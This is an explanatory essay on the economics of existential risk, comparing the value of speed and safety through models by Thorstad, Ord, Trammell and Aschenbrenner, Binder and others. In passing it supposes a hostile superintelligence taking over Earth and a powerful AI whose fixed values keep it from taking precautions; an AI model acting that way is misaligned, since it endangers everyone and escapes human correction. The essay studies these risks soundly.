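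Five per cent of a century is five years, so a one-point reduction in risk is worth giving up only about five years of civilisation here, compared with more than 10 million years of delay on Bostrom's assumptions. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain no more than v, because the next century would be just as dangerous. The benefits of speed and safety are therefore close in size, and a decade's delay for a one-point reduction in risk would lose more than it gained.

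The risk level has opposite effects in the two models. In the break-even formula, a higher risk (a lower p) makes a one-point gain more valuable. The gain justifies almost twice as much delay if p is 50% as it does if p is 99%. But that formula assumes that survivors of the transition will have the whole of T to enjoy. If similar dangers return every century, a high risk now is a sign that the survivors won't last long either, which makes the gain less valuable.

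Later centuries may be more valuable than this one, because more people may be alive and their lives may be better. Thorstad calculates how much this would add to the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the value of each century grew with the square of the time elapsed, the cut would gain 4.5v. If it grew with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, the cut would gain about 60v. These gains are much larger than they would be without growth, but still far from astronomical. If the risk is only 0.2% per century, cutting it by a tenth gains about 50,000v with quadratic growth and 75 million v with cubic growth. So growth raises the value of reducing risk much more for people who think the risk is low than for those who think it is high.

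Making every century a little safer also doesn't help much. In the version without growth, lowering the risk in every century from 20% to 18% gains only five ninths of v. Lowering it to 2% gains 45v, but it is hard to think of anything people could do now that would have such an effect for millions of years.

### Will the risk fall?

A pessimist about present risk can still defend Bostrom's conclusion by adopting the "time of perils" view and arguing that the danger will pass within a few centuries. Thorstad models it by keeping the risk at r for N centuries and then lowering it permanently to r<sub>l</sub>. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

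fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × v(1 − r<sub>l</sub>)/r<sub>l</sub>

Everything before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than v. Everything after it is the increased chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what a safe future is worth. Applied to a cut from 20% to 19%, the formula gives these gains, in centuries of present value:

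| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 80 | 41 | 13 | 1.5 |

The gain is large only if the risk soon falls very far. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, followed by a long life, with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

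Defenders give several reasons to expect a steep fall in risk. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought the danger came from humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how greater wisdom or these virtues would reduce risk enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people neglects the other 95%, uniting all countries would give their common government at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a much larger change.

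Some also hope that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. This would protect them well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord himself puts the total existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would protect people from a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, or from terrorists who could spread a pathogen between planets. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but people won't build them for many centuries. Thorstad also considers growth models in which richer societies buy more safety, and finds them inconclusive.

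Thorstad leaves AI out of the published paper because the questions it raises are too large. In an earlier version on the EA Forum, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022), he suggested that arguments for a sufficiently steep fall in risk are too weak unless they appeal to AI. One commenter argued that AI systems that reliably did what people wanted could block attacks by those that didn't, and could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. This would require something like the lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which could preserve bad institutions as well as good ones. The commenter also expected cheap detection and sterilisation to make civilisation immune to biological attack. These are forecasts about technologies that don't yet exist, and Thorstad points out that later technologies could just as well be more destructive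 than present ones.

The commenter's better point was that defenders need to show only a reasonable chance that risk will fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk will drop to one in a million per century from the next century onwards, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. If it drops, surviving this century is worth about a million centuries of value, so a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival is worth 10,000 centuries. Multiplying by the 1% chance of the drop gives an expected gain of 100 centuries, or 10,000 years, instead of five years. Almost all of this value comes from the unlikely safe future, much as it came from low values of r in Tarsney's model.

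Another commenter objected to treating the risk in each century as independent of the others. If forecasters expect a basketball team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, the most likely explanation is that the team was better than they thought rather than repeatedly lucky. Likewise, if humanity survives the next 79 centuries, that is evidence that the risk was never as high as 20%, and the 80th century is probably fairly safe too. This is some reason to expect survivors to face lower risk even if nobody acts to reduce it. But it doesn't make survival itself more likely, and a world that was safe all along has less need for a slower transition.

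Thorstad's objection therefore works against anyone who infers from high risk alone that reducing it must be astronomically valuable, but it works less well against Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed. The delay worth accepting falls from thousands of years to about five only if we are nearly certain that humanity will never become safe, and doubts about the existing arguments for safety don't justify that much confidence.

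## Is reaching advanced technology sooner good at all?

Bostrom ranks safety above speed, but he still treats each year of delay as a loss. That makes sense if humanity's future will end on a fixed date. But if progress also brings that date closer, reaching advanced technology sooner might gain nothing.

### The case for growth

Many people want new technology soon because they think progress makes life better. In *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen makes a long-term version of this argument. He compares the best social processes to a "Crusonia plant", an imaginary crop that grows by itself and yields more every year. Its future harvests would eventually outweigh almost anything its owner could gain by neglecting it, and Cowen thinks the same is true of economic growth.

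His main evidence is the effect of compound growth. In a summary of the book for the online magazine Cato Unbound (2019), he says that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. Adding two percentage points to a country's growth rate would make its income after 55.5 years roughly three times what it would otherwise have been, because 1.02<sup>55.5</sup> is about 3. Cowen largely rejects pure time preference, so these differences matter a great deal to him.

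He favours growth only if it is sustainable and respects absolute human rights, and his measure of wealth includes leisure and the state of the environment. He also admits that his argument would fail if improvements tended to reverse themselves.

In 2019, Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for a "new science of progress". The writers who took up the idea became known as the progress studies movement. They study how progress happens and generally want more of it.

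In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord accepts that progress has made people's lives longer, freer and more prosperous, and describes himself as an advocate for it. But he points out that we can't tell from past improvements whether progress is also shortening the future.

### What an advancement does to the curve

Ord imagines a burst of faster progress that leaves science, technology, institutions and morals all one year ahead of where they would have been. He calls this shift an advancement, and it makes every later stage arrive a year sooner too. He suggests that advancing even one year might take as much effort as everyone now alive could supply in a year.

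To work out what an advancement of length δt is worth, divide the area under the curve into three pieces:

- **A** is the value of the next δt years, at roughly the present rate, v₀.
- **B** is the value of everything after that, up to the date when humanity would end by default.
- **C** is the value of a further δt years beyond that date, at roughly the final rate, v<sub>τ</sub>.

Without the advancement, the future is worth A + B. With it, civilisation skips A and starts at B. Whether it also gets C depends on what ends civilisation.

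If the end has a fixed date, such as the day an asteroid hits, humanity reaches its final stage early and has δt years left over. The future is then worth B + C, and the change in value is

C − A ≈ (v<sub>τ</sub> − v₀) × δt

If progress itself leads to the end, for example through an invention that soon kills everyone, the end also comes δt years sooner. The future is then worth only B, and the change is

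−A ≈ −v₀ × δt

Suppose a civilisation has ten years left. Its value per year rises from 1 to 10 and would then stay at 10 if the civilisation survived longer. A one-year advancement has these effects:

| Case | Value in each of the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 55 |
| Advancement, fixed end | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 64 |
| Advancement, end moves too | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 0 | 54 |

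The advancement gains 9 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if the end comes a year sooner. Even then, life is better in each of the first nine years, so people living in those years would see only benefits. The whole loss falls in the tenth year, when nobody is left. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

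Neither formula includes the length of the future, so a one-year advancement is worth the same to a civilisation that lasts a million years as to one that lasts a billion, if their final rates are equal. This is why advancements are worth so much less than reducing existential risk when the future is long.

Ord thinks economists often miss the problem because they model progress as continuing forever. In such models there is always a better year to bring forward, so economists don't have to consider what happens when the years run out. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor is paid with money from the next. Pure time preference can also hide the problem, because it gives little weight to the people who lose the final year.

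### How likely must a fixed end be?

Let q be the probability that an advancement brings the end forward by the same amount. The advancement has positive expected value if

(1 − q)(v<sub>τ</sub> − v₀) − q × v₀ > 0

or, rearranged, if

q < 1 − v₀ / v<sub>τ</sub>

With a present rate of 1 and a final rate of 10, the advancement is good if q is below 90%. With a final rate of 2, it gains 1 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if the end moves, so it is good only if q is below 50%. If the final rate is lower than the present one, because civilisation declines before it ends, a permanent advancement is bad whether or not the end moves.

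Ord thinks a high final rate is a promising way to save the case for progress, but he doesn't estimate q. He counts the death of the sun, supervolcanoes and asteroids as fixed ends. His examples of ends that could move are nuclear war, running out of resources, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. Permanent totalitarian rule could be either kind, depending on whether progress makes it begin sooner.

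Ord puts natural risk so low that if humanity ends within the next few centuries, we will probably have caused it. But if humanity survives those centuries, it might last until the stars burn out, so a high risk this century doesn't imply that q is close to 100%.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an online essay replying to Ord, tries to settle the matter by comparing what is at stake in each kind of future. A civilisation that lasts until a fixed end has probably spread through space, governed itself wisely and had a long time to improve. If most of the value lies in futures like that, people should act as if they were in one and speed up. But the essay also gives a counterexample, in which slowing down is better because futures with a movable end are 15 times as likely and those with a fixed end are only 10 times as valuable.

 

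Comparisons of total value can mislead here, though, because an advancement doesn't multiply the total. By Ord's formula, advancement gains nothing extra from a future that is a thousand times longer but no better per year. The essay's argument therefore depends on a high final rate of value per year, which settling space might provide. If that rate were a billion times the present one, even a chance slightly above one in a billion that the end is fixed would be enough for the argument. As in Tarsney's model, the answer could then rest on an improbable future of enormous value. The essay also concedes that hurrying may make a self-inflicted end more likely, which would change the odds used in the calculation.

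### Permanent speed-ups

An advancement happens once, but people might also find a way to progress faster forever. If they permanently achieved in 100 years what would have taken 101, Ord would call this a speed-up with a factor γ of 1.01. It squeezes the curve sideways, so the civilisation passes through its default stages in a time of τ/γ. With a fixed end, it spends the time saved at roughly the final rate. The change in value is

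(v<sub>τ</sub> − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ

If the end moves as well, humanity has the same stages but less time in each, and the change is

−v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ

Suppose the future lasts 1,000 years and its value per year rises steadily from 1 to 10, averaging 5.5. A 1% speed-up saves about 9.9 years. It gains about 45 units of value if the end date is fixed and loses about 54 if the end moves earlier by the years saved. The speed-up is therefore good in expectation only if q, the probability that the end moves, is below 45%. Advancing the same trajectory by one year is good in expectation as long as q is below 90%. The speed-up requires a lower q because it shortens the high-value years as well as the low-value ones.

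Real speed-ups may also be rarer than they look. Farming made later progress faster, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. Any one group of early farmers probably brought forward a change that was coming anyway, which would make their contribution an advancement rather than a speed-up.

### Replies to Ord

One reply is that hurrying could let humanity skip some danger. Let h be the chance that humanity ends during the next year, and let W be the value of everything afterwards if it survives. Counting the coming year in full, the future is worth v₀ + (1 − h)W. If an advancement skips both the year and its risk, the future is worth W, so the change is

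hW − v₀

If W is worth 10,000 years at the present rate, the advancement is good whenever h is above one in 10,000. The advancement can be good even though it makes all later risks arrive sooner.

The reply works for state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. If two countries have missiles on high alert and will eventually agree to stand them down, reaching the agreement a year sooner removes a year of danger. It doesn't work for transition risk, which people face once, when they go through a change. If the first use of some machine has a 5% chance of killing everyone, building it a year sooner leaves the chance at 5%. The balance also depends on how growth changes the risks, for instance by making people willing to pay more for safety.

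Others say that societies need steady growth of around 3% to 5% a year to remain stable. Ord finds this plausible, but the argument would justify faster growth in an economy growing at 2% and perhaps not in one already growing at 5%. It also doesn't answer his objection, since growth could prevent a collapse now and still bring the end closer.

The movable-end formula also has an exception when the present rate is negative, because skipping a year is then a gain. Someone who thinks the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives could want the world to move through this stage faster, provided that progress eventually ends factory farming. Cowen acknowledges that his book gives little guidance on weighing human interests against those of animals. Few advocates of progress would want to base their case on the claim that the world currently has negative value.

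Ord's argument seems to refute the claim that moving everything forward must be good. It doesn't imply that progress is bad or that stagnation would be better. Its main practical lesson is that people should care more about which things they speed up.

### Changing the order of technologies

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 20 and a defence against it in year 30, and that each year in between carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, or about 1% in total. Bringing both technologies forward by five years leaves the total risk unchanged, because the gap is still ten years, but bringing only the defence forward by five years halves it.

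Bostrom (2002) introduced this idea in *Existential Risks* as differential technological development. He thought people probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but they could still influence when it arrived relative to other technologies. In a later version quoted by Wen (2024), he recommends slowing harmful technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that affect existential risk.

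Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, develop the idea for governments and research funders. They recommend advancing three kinds of technology, which Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates:

- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, American engineers fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use.
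- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm without changing its source, as a vaccine does for a pathogen.
- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

The order of past inventions often seems to have been partly luck. Sandberg suggests that developing vaccines before long sea voyages began could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. The timing of safety measures matters too. The military resented the locks on nuclear weapons, was slow to adopt them, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

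Speeding up protective technologies has an advantage over banning dangerous ones, because a ban can fail if any one of many developers ignores it, while a protective technology may need only one willing funder. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it. Supporting a substitute can make it cheaper, as with solar power, where the price of a panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped.

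Ord points out that if advancing everything together would be bad, but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. This is uncomfortable for the progress movement, because those parts might include much of science and economic growth.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offers a more optimistic version, which he proposed in November 2023 as "d/acc". His update, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), describes it as decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The aim is to keep developing technology quickly while favouring technologies that help people defend themselves. He links defence to decentralisation because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful authority to protect them. The idea soon attracted practical support from the start-up incubator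 Entrepreneur First, which launched a programme for defensive technologies, according to 80,000 Hours.

But even defensive acceleration may need a way to slow down. According to Coinlive, Buterin's update also proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and creating the ability to impose a worldwide "soft pause" through control of computer hardware.

### A vaccine that spreads by itself

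Self-spreading vaccines are a hard case for this approach. Researchers have proposed putting a vaccine into a virus that passes between wild animals, to immunise a whole population without catching every animal. This might stop a disease before it reached people. But research into making engineered viruses spread could also help someone design a weapon, and a released virus might behave in ways its makers didn't expect.

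The protective and harmful uses of this research draw on much of the same knowledge, so calling it "defensive" doesn't help a funder decide whether to speed it up or slow it down. Sandberg recommends looking for substitutes, such as delivering the vaccine without a virus, or using a virus that can't pass on its modifications. His advice is more useful than a verdict on the whole field, though a vaccine that spreads less may protect fewer animals.

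Which side would gain is hard to predict because it depends on other technologies. If companies carefully screen orders for synthetic DNA and doctors can detect new diseases within days, attackers may get little from the research. If DNA synthesis becomes cheap and unmonitored first, they may get much more. A health agency would also have to test its vaccine and monitor it for years, while an attacker would not.

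Experts have badly misjudged simpler cases. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to build stealth aircraft.

Some dangers are much easier to predict. For example, quantum computers will threaten most current encryption, so cryptographers are already developing codes that can resist them. The danger is specific, and the defence addresses it directly. Sandberg thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. These technologies drive most great transitions, so a funder may be able to choose particular safeguards well without knowing whether to speed up the transition itself.

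## Can a faster transition be the safer one?

If people already have technologies that could destroy them, and later technologies would protect them, a slower transition leaves them in danger for longer. Ranking safety above speed, as Bostrom does, therefore doesn't necessarily favour a slow transition.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Every month without the operation carries some chance of a fatal heart attack (state risk), and the operation carries its own chance of death (transition risk). He prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette because a patient who refuses surgery is still in danger, unlike someone who refuses to play roulette.

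To compare a fast transition with a slow one, add up the hazard rate over all the years of exposure. If the total is X, the probability of survival is

S = e<sup>−X</sup>

At a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, for instance, the chance of surviving each year is 99.5%. Multiplying 0.995 by itself a hundred times gives about 61%, which is also e<sup>−0.5</sup>. Suppose that people face this hazard during a dangerous stage of technology that takes 100 years to cross, and that the world is safe afterwards. Doubling the speed could have very different effects:

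| How people cross the stage | Yearly hazard | Years | Total hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Double speed, same yearly hazard | 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Double speed, twice the yearly hazard | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Double speed, four times the yearly hazard | 2% | 50 | 1 | 37% |

If the danger comes from the level of technology, as with a stockpile of weapons, a faster transition reduces the total risk because the yearly hazard stays the same for fewer years. If the danger comes from the speed of change, because people introduce new things faster than they can test them, a faster transition raises the yearly hazard. That increase may cancel the benefit of a shorter transition or far outweigh it.

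The case for speed also depends on the transition ending in safety. If the next stage were just as dangerous, people who got through the first in 50 years would face the same level of risk for the next 50, and their chance of surviving the century would still be 61%.

### Why a richer world might be safer

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad doubted that the risk would ever fall far enough. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, gave an economic reason to think it might. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might rise while a society is developing dangerous technologies and fall once it is rich enough to spend heavily on controlling them. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed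 a similar curve for pollution.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, later rebuilt the model. They begin without any safety policy, and let the hazard rate δ depend only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard is then

X = ∫ δ(A) / s(A) dA

where s(A) is how fast technology is advancing when it reaches level A. Dividing by the speed gives the time people spend at each level. If they move faster, they spend less time at every level, including the worst ones, so the total falls. People living through the acceleration might see the yearly hazard climb and conclude that speed was making the world more dangerous, but they would be wrong about the total.

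However, survival is possible only if X is finite, so the hazard must fall towards zero over time, and quickly enough to keep X finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner, an imaginary government for the whole world, which decides how much consumption to give up for safety:

C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

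Technology A is the most that people could consume, C is what they do consume, and x is the fraction of A that they consume, so a lower x means they give up more consumption for safety. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. Since α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society could always reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

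One more number, γ, describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, an extra pound is worth only about 35% as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the best policy satisfies

C<sup>1−γ</sup> = β × δ × v

The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small proportion. The right side is the expected loss from doing so, since higher consumption raises the chance that a catastrophe will destroy the future, which the planner values at v.

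If γ is greater than 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while v levels off. The hazard must therefore shrink too, and it eventually falls exponentially, which keeps the total hazard over time finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the total finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero. So in this model humanity has a chance of long-run survival only if γ is greater than 1. This result holds at any discount rate, so it doesn't require the planner to care much about distant generations.

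Faster growth then helps in two ways. People spend less time at each dangerous level, and a planner who expects a richer future has more reason to protect it now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation in which γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year, and the hazard today is 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about 25 years, to roughly 0.16% a year, and then falls. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, people would skip a total hazard of 0.011, and their chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

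That is a small gain for such a large change, since Ord suggests that even a one-year advancement might take a year's effort from everyone alive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research would. Their model gives stronger support to the claim that a general slowdown could increase risk than to the claim that general acceleration is a good way to reduce it.

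### What would reverse the result

Safety measures may not speed up when technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology, A, times x, and x falls as (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup> whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)<sup>1.5</sup>, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about this situation, and expect institutions to keep to their usual timetables while technology advances rapidly.

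Speed itself can also be dangerous. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2<sup>ζ</sup> and halves the years of exposure, so it multiplies the total risk by 2<sup>ζ−1</sup>. Without a policy response, speed reduces total risk if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1. The economist Chad Jones has modelled risky inventions as Russian roulette, in which ζ is 1 and speed doesn't change the total risk.

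A good policy response can raise the threshold. Once the planner is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration reduces total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). That limit is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ, so acceleration can still reduce total risk even if doubling the speed quadruples the hazard. But this depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases does this, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of the model is far from a thorough study of transition risk.

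When a stage carries both kinds of risk, the safest speed can lie somewhere in the middle. Suppose that, of the original 0.5% yearly hazard, people face 0.4% at any speed, while the other 0.1% rises with the square of the speed:

| Speed | Years in the stage | Yearly hazard | Total hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 | 0.425% | 0.85 | 43% |
| Normal | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| Double | 50 | 0.8% | 0.4 | 67% |
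| Four times | 25 | 2% | 0.5 | 61% |
| Eight times | 12.5 | 6.8% | 0.85 | 43% |

In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business essay about the revision, tells executives that they can outrun risk, but it also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the safest rate can be finite. In the table, people who go at four times the normal speed are no safer than those who keep to it.

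A more serious problem is the assumption of a planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, Carl Shulman objected that countries, however rich, may spend money on war and dangerous technology for fear of being conquered. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads while their citizens were getting richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also mentions that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. It adds that if people fix the values of a powerful AI system before anyone realises that growth is dangerous, the system may never take the necessary precautions.

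Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result, but they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. An arms race could well be such a failure, so their argument is much stronger for a world that can agree on safety measures than for one in which each country fears that its rivals will ignore them.

Acceleration can also do harm when γ is below 1. Catastrophe is then certain eventually at any pace, but acceleration can bring it sooner. A society that stopped where the hazard was 0.01% a year could expect to last 10,000 years, while one that moved on to a permanent hazard of 0.5% a year could expect only 200.

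### The danger of standing still

If people stopped developing new technology altogether, they would avoid further transition risk but make the present hazard permanent. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, they would have a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years.

Going back wouldn't help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If such disasters happened often enough, people would presumably fail to survive one of the repeats.

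MacAskill has made a similar argument by comparing humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope. The climber could fall while moving, but will eventually tire and fall by staying in one spot, so the only safe place is the top. The comparison assumes that there is a top and that the climber can reach it.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology can grow too slowly for humanity to survive. With the values from their simulation, humanity has a chance of long-run survival only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Any steady percentage growth rate is enough, but a rate that keeps falling may not be, because safety spending then rises too slowly.

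A person who cares only about the next few decades might still prefer to stop technological development. On the simulated path, the hazard adds up to about 0.032 over the next 25 years, compared with 0.025 if it stayed at today's level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their conference slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual view that longtermists want caution and everyone else wants the benefits soon. A society that stopped at today's hazard would accumulate as much risk in about 430 years as the simulated path does over its entire future.

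In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, one commenter suggested that the case for speed fails if the coming peak in risk is high enough. If people are going to cross the peak anyway, and the danger depends only on the level of technology, a higher peak gives them more reason to cross quickly. But a high peak is a good reason to delay if they could use the time to lower it, or to never cross if their present situation is almost perfectly safe. The present situation probably isn't that safe, since nuclear weapons already exist. As *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues, one can accept that standing still is risky and still think that moving ahead would be riskier in a particular case.

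### When to stop waiting

Suppose a technology would end the background danger if it worked, but might kill everyone when people first used it. Waiting gives them time to make it safer, but they remain exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this choice by Binder (2021). The probability of reaching a safe future by waiting t years is

W(t) = e<sup>−ht</sup> × (1 − R(t))

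Here h is the yearly background hazard and R(t) is the risk of using the technology after t years. The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the technology then works. Binder's rule is to keep waiting while the second factor grows by a larger percentage each year than the first shrinks.

A transition might start with a 20% risk of failure that falls by 10% of its current value each year, while the background extinction hazard stays at 0.1% a year. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 18%, which raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. That proportional gain of 2.5% is 25 times the background hazard, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After about 30 years, the risk is down to 1%. Waiting another year would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, which no longer makes up for the background hazard.

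If the risk falls continuously at a rate k, the best time to stop waiting is when

R = h / (h + k)

With h at 0.001 and k at 0.1, this gives 0.99%, which takes 30 years to reach. Changing one number at a time gives quite different waits:

| Change from the example | Risk at which to go ahead | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 30 years |
| Initial risk of 5% | 1% | 16 years |
| Initial risk of 50% | 1% | 39 years |
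| Background hazard of 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 53 years |
| Background hazard of 1% a year | 9% | 8 years |
| Risk falls 30% a year | 0.3% | 14 years |
| Risk falls 2% a year | 4.8% | 72 years |
| Risk falls 0.4% a year | 20% | None |

The initial risk affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should finally accept. The wait should be longest when safety progresses at an intermediate speed, because fast progress soon gives people most of the benefit of waiting, while extremely slow progress brings too little benefit to justify the background hazard.

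In the example, using the technology immediately gives an 80% chance of a safe future, while waiting 30 years gives 96%. Waiting 20 or 40 years gives between 95% and 96%. So if the example's numbers are right, avoiding immediate use matters much more than choosing the exact date.

Different people may also use different hazard rates. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war could treat that as its own background hazard. It would then be willing to go ahead at a risk of up to 9%, although the best threshold for humanity is 1%. Safety research could then backfire. If researchers reduced the risk from 12% to 8% and published their method, the government might go ahead with a technology it would otherwise have left alone.

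The rule also has the uncomfortable implication that a technology can be worth using even if it never becomes safe. If the background hazard never falls below some positive level, waiting forever means certain extinction, so even a technology with a 90% chance of killing everyone is eventually worth using. This holds only if nothing else can reduce the background hazard. The model also treats all safe futures as equally good and assumes that waiting reliably makes the technology safer. The recommended wait tends to be much shorter in timing models that count ordinary deaths as part of the hazard of waiting.

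### How good is the evidence for the numbers?

The background hazard of 0.1% a year is a convention. Nicholas Stern used it in his review of the economics of climate change, and later authors have often adopted it. The fossil record gives better evidence about natural dangers. In one estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. But the fossil record is little help in estimating the risk of nuclear war or engineered diseases. Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year. It is a judgement and includes the risk from AI, so it can't serve as the background hazard in deciding when to use AI.

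Economists have more evidence about γ, which they have estimated from asset prices and from how much people choose to work. Most of the estimates are above 1, as the growth model requires. But they come from choices about ordinary consumption, which may not show how much a society would give up to reduce a small risk of extinction, especially if the danger has never occurred and the people at risk don't believe in it. Pollution is also an imperfect guide, because people can see and smell it, and can correct their mistakes after it has harmed them.

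The evidence is much weaker on whether safety spending can keep up with danger at all. Aschenbrenner (2019), in a draft of his paper, used a hazard of the form

δ = δ̄ × C<sup>ε</sup> × H<sup>−β</sup>

Here H is the quantity of safety goods, such as reliable locks on nuclear weapons, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. Both the world economy and the danger seem to have grown over the past century, while the share of spending on safety doesn't seem to have fallen. This suggests that ε is larger than β, which would make a bigger economy more dangerous unless it devotes a growing share of spending to safety. But Aschenbrenner couldn't find good data on safety spending.

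In Aschenbrenner's model, catastrophe is inevitable if ε is too much larger than β. This happens when (ε − β)/β is greater than the percentage of long-run economic growth per person that comes from each 1% of population growth. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of that growth between 0.5% and 2%. He uses 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β, which gives 0.33 and leaves humanity a chance. If ε were 0.5, the result would be 0.67, and whether catastrophe was inevitable would depend on which growth estimate was right. Aschenbrenner sets aside the case where catastrophe is inevitable because nothing anyone did would change the outcome. That is reasonable for someone choosing a policy, but it isn't evidence that catastrophe can be avoided.

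People also draw different lessons from the same models. When promoting his work, Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes from the models of Jones and Aschenbrenner that safety may deserve more weight than faster growth, since richer societies increasingly choose safety. Both conclusions can hold if growth funds safety, but they would lead a government with a fixed research budget to spend it differently.

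Trammell and Aschenbrenner give no estimate for ζ, which determines whether speed itself is dangerous. The 10% yearly fall in risk in the timing example is also only an illustration, since nobody can yet measure the risk of first using a superintelligent system or how fast that risk is falling. According to *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, an essay on how to extend such models, it isn't yet known how well this abstract approach works for existential risk.

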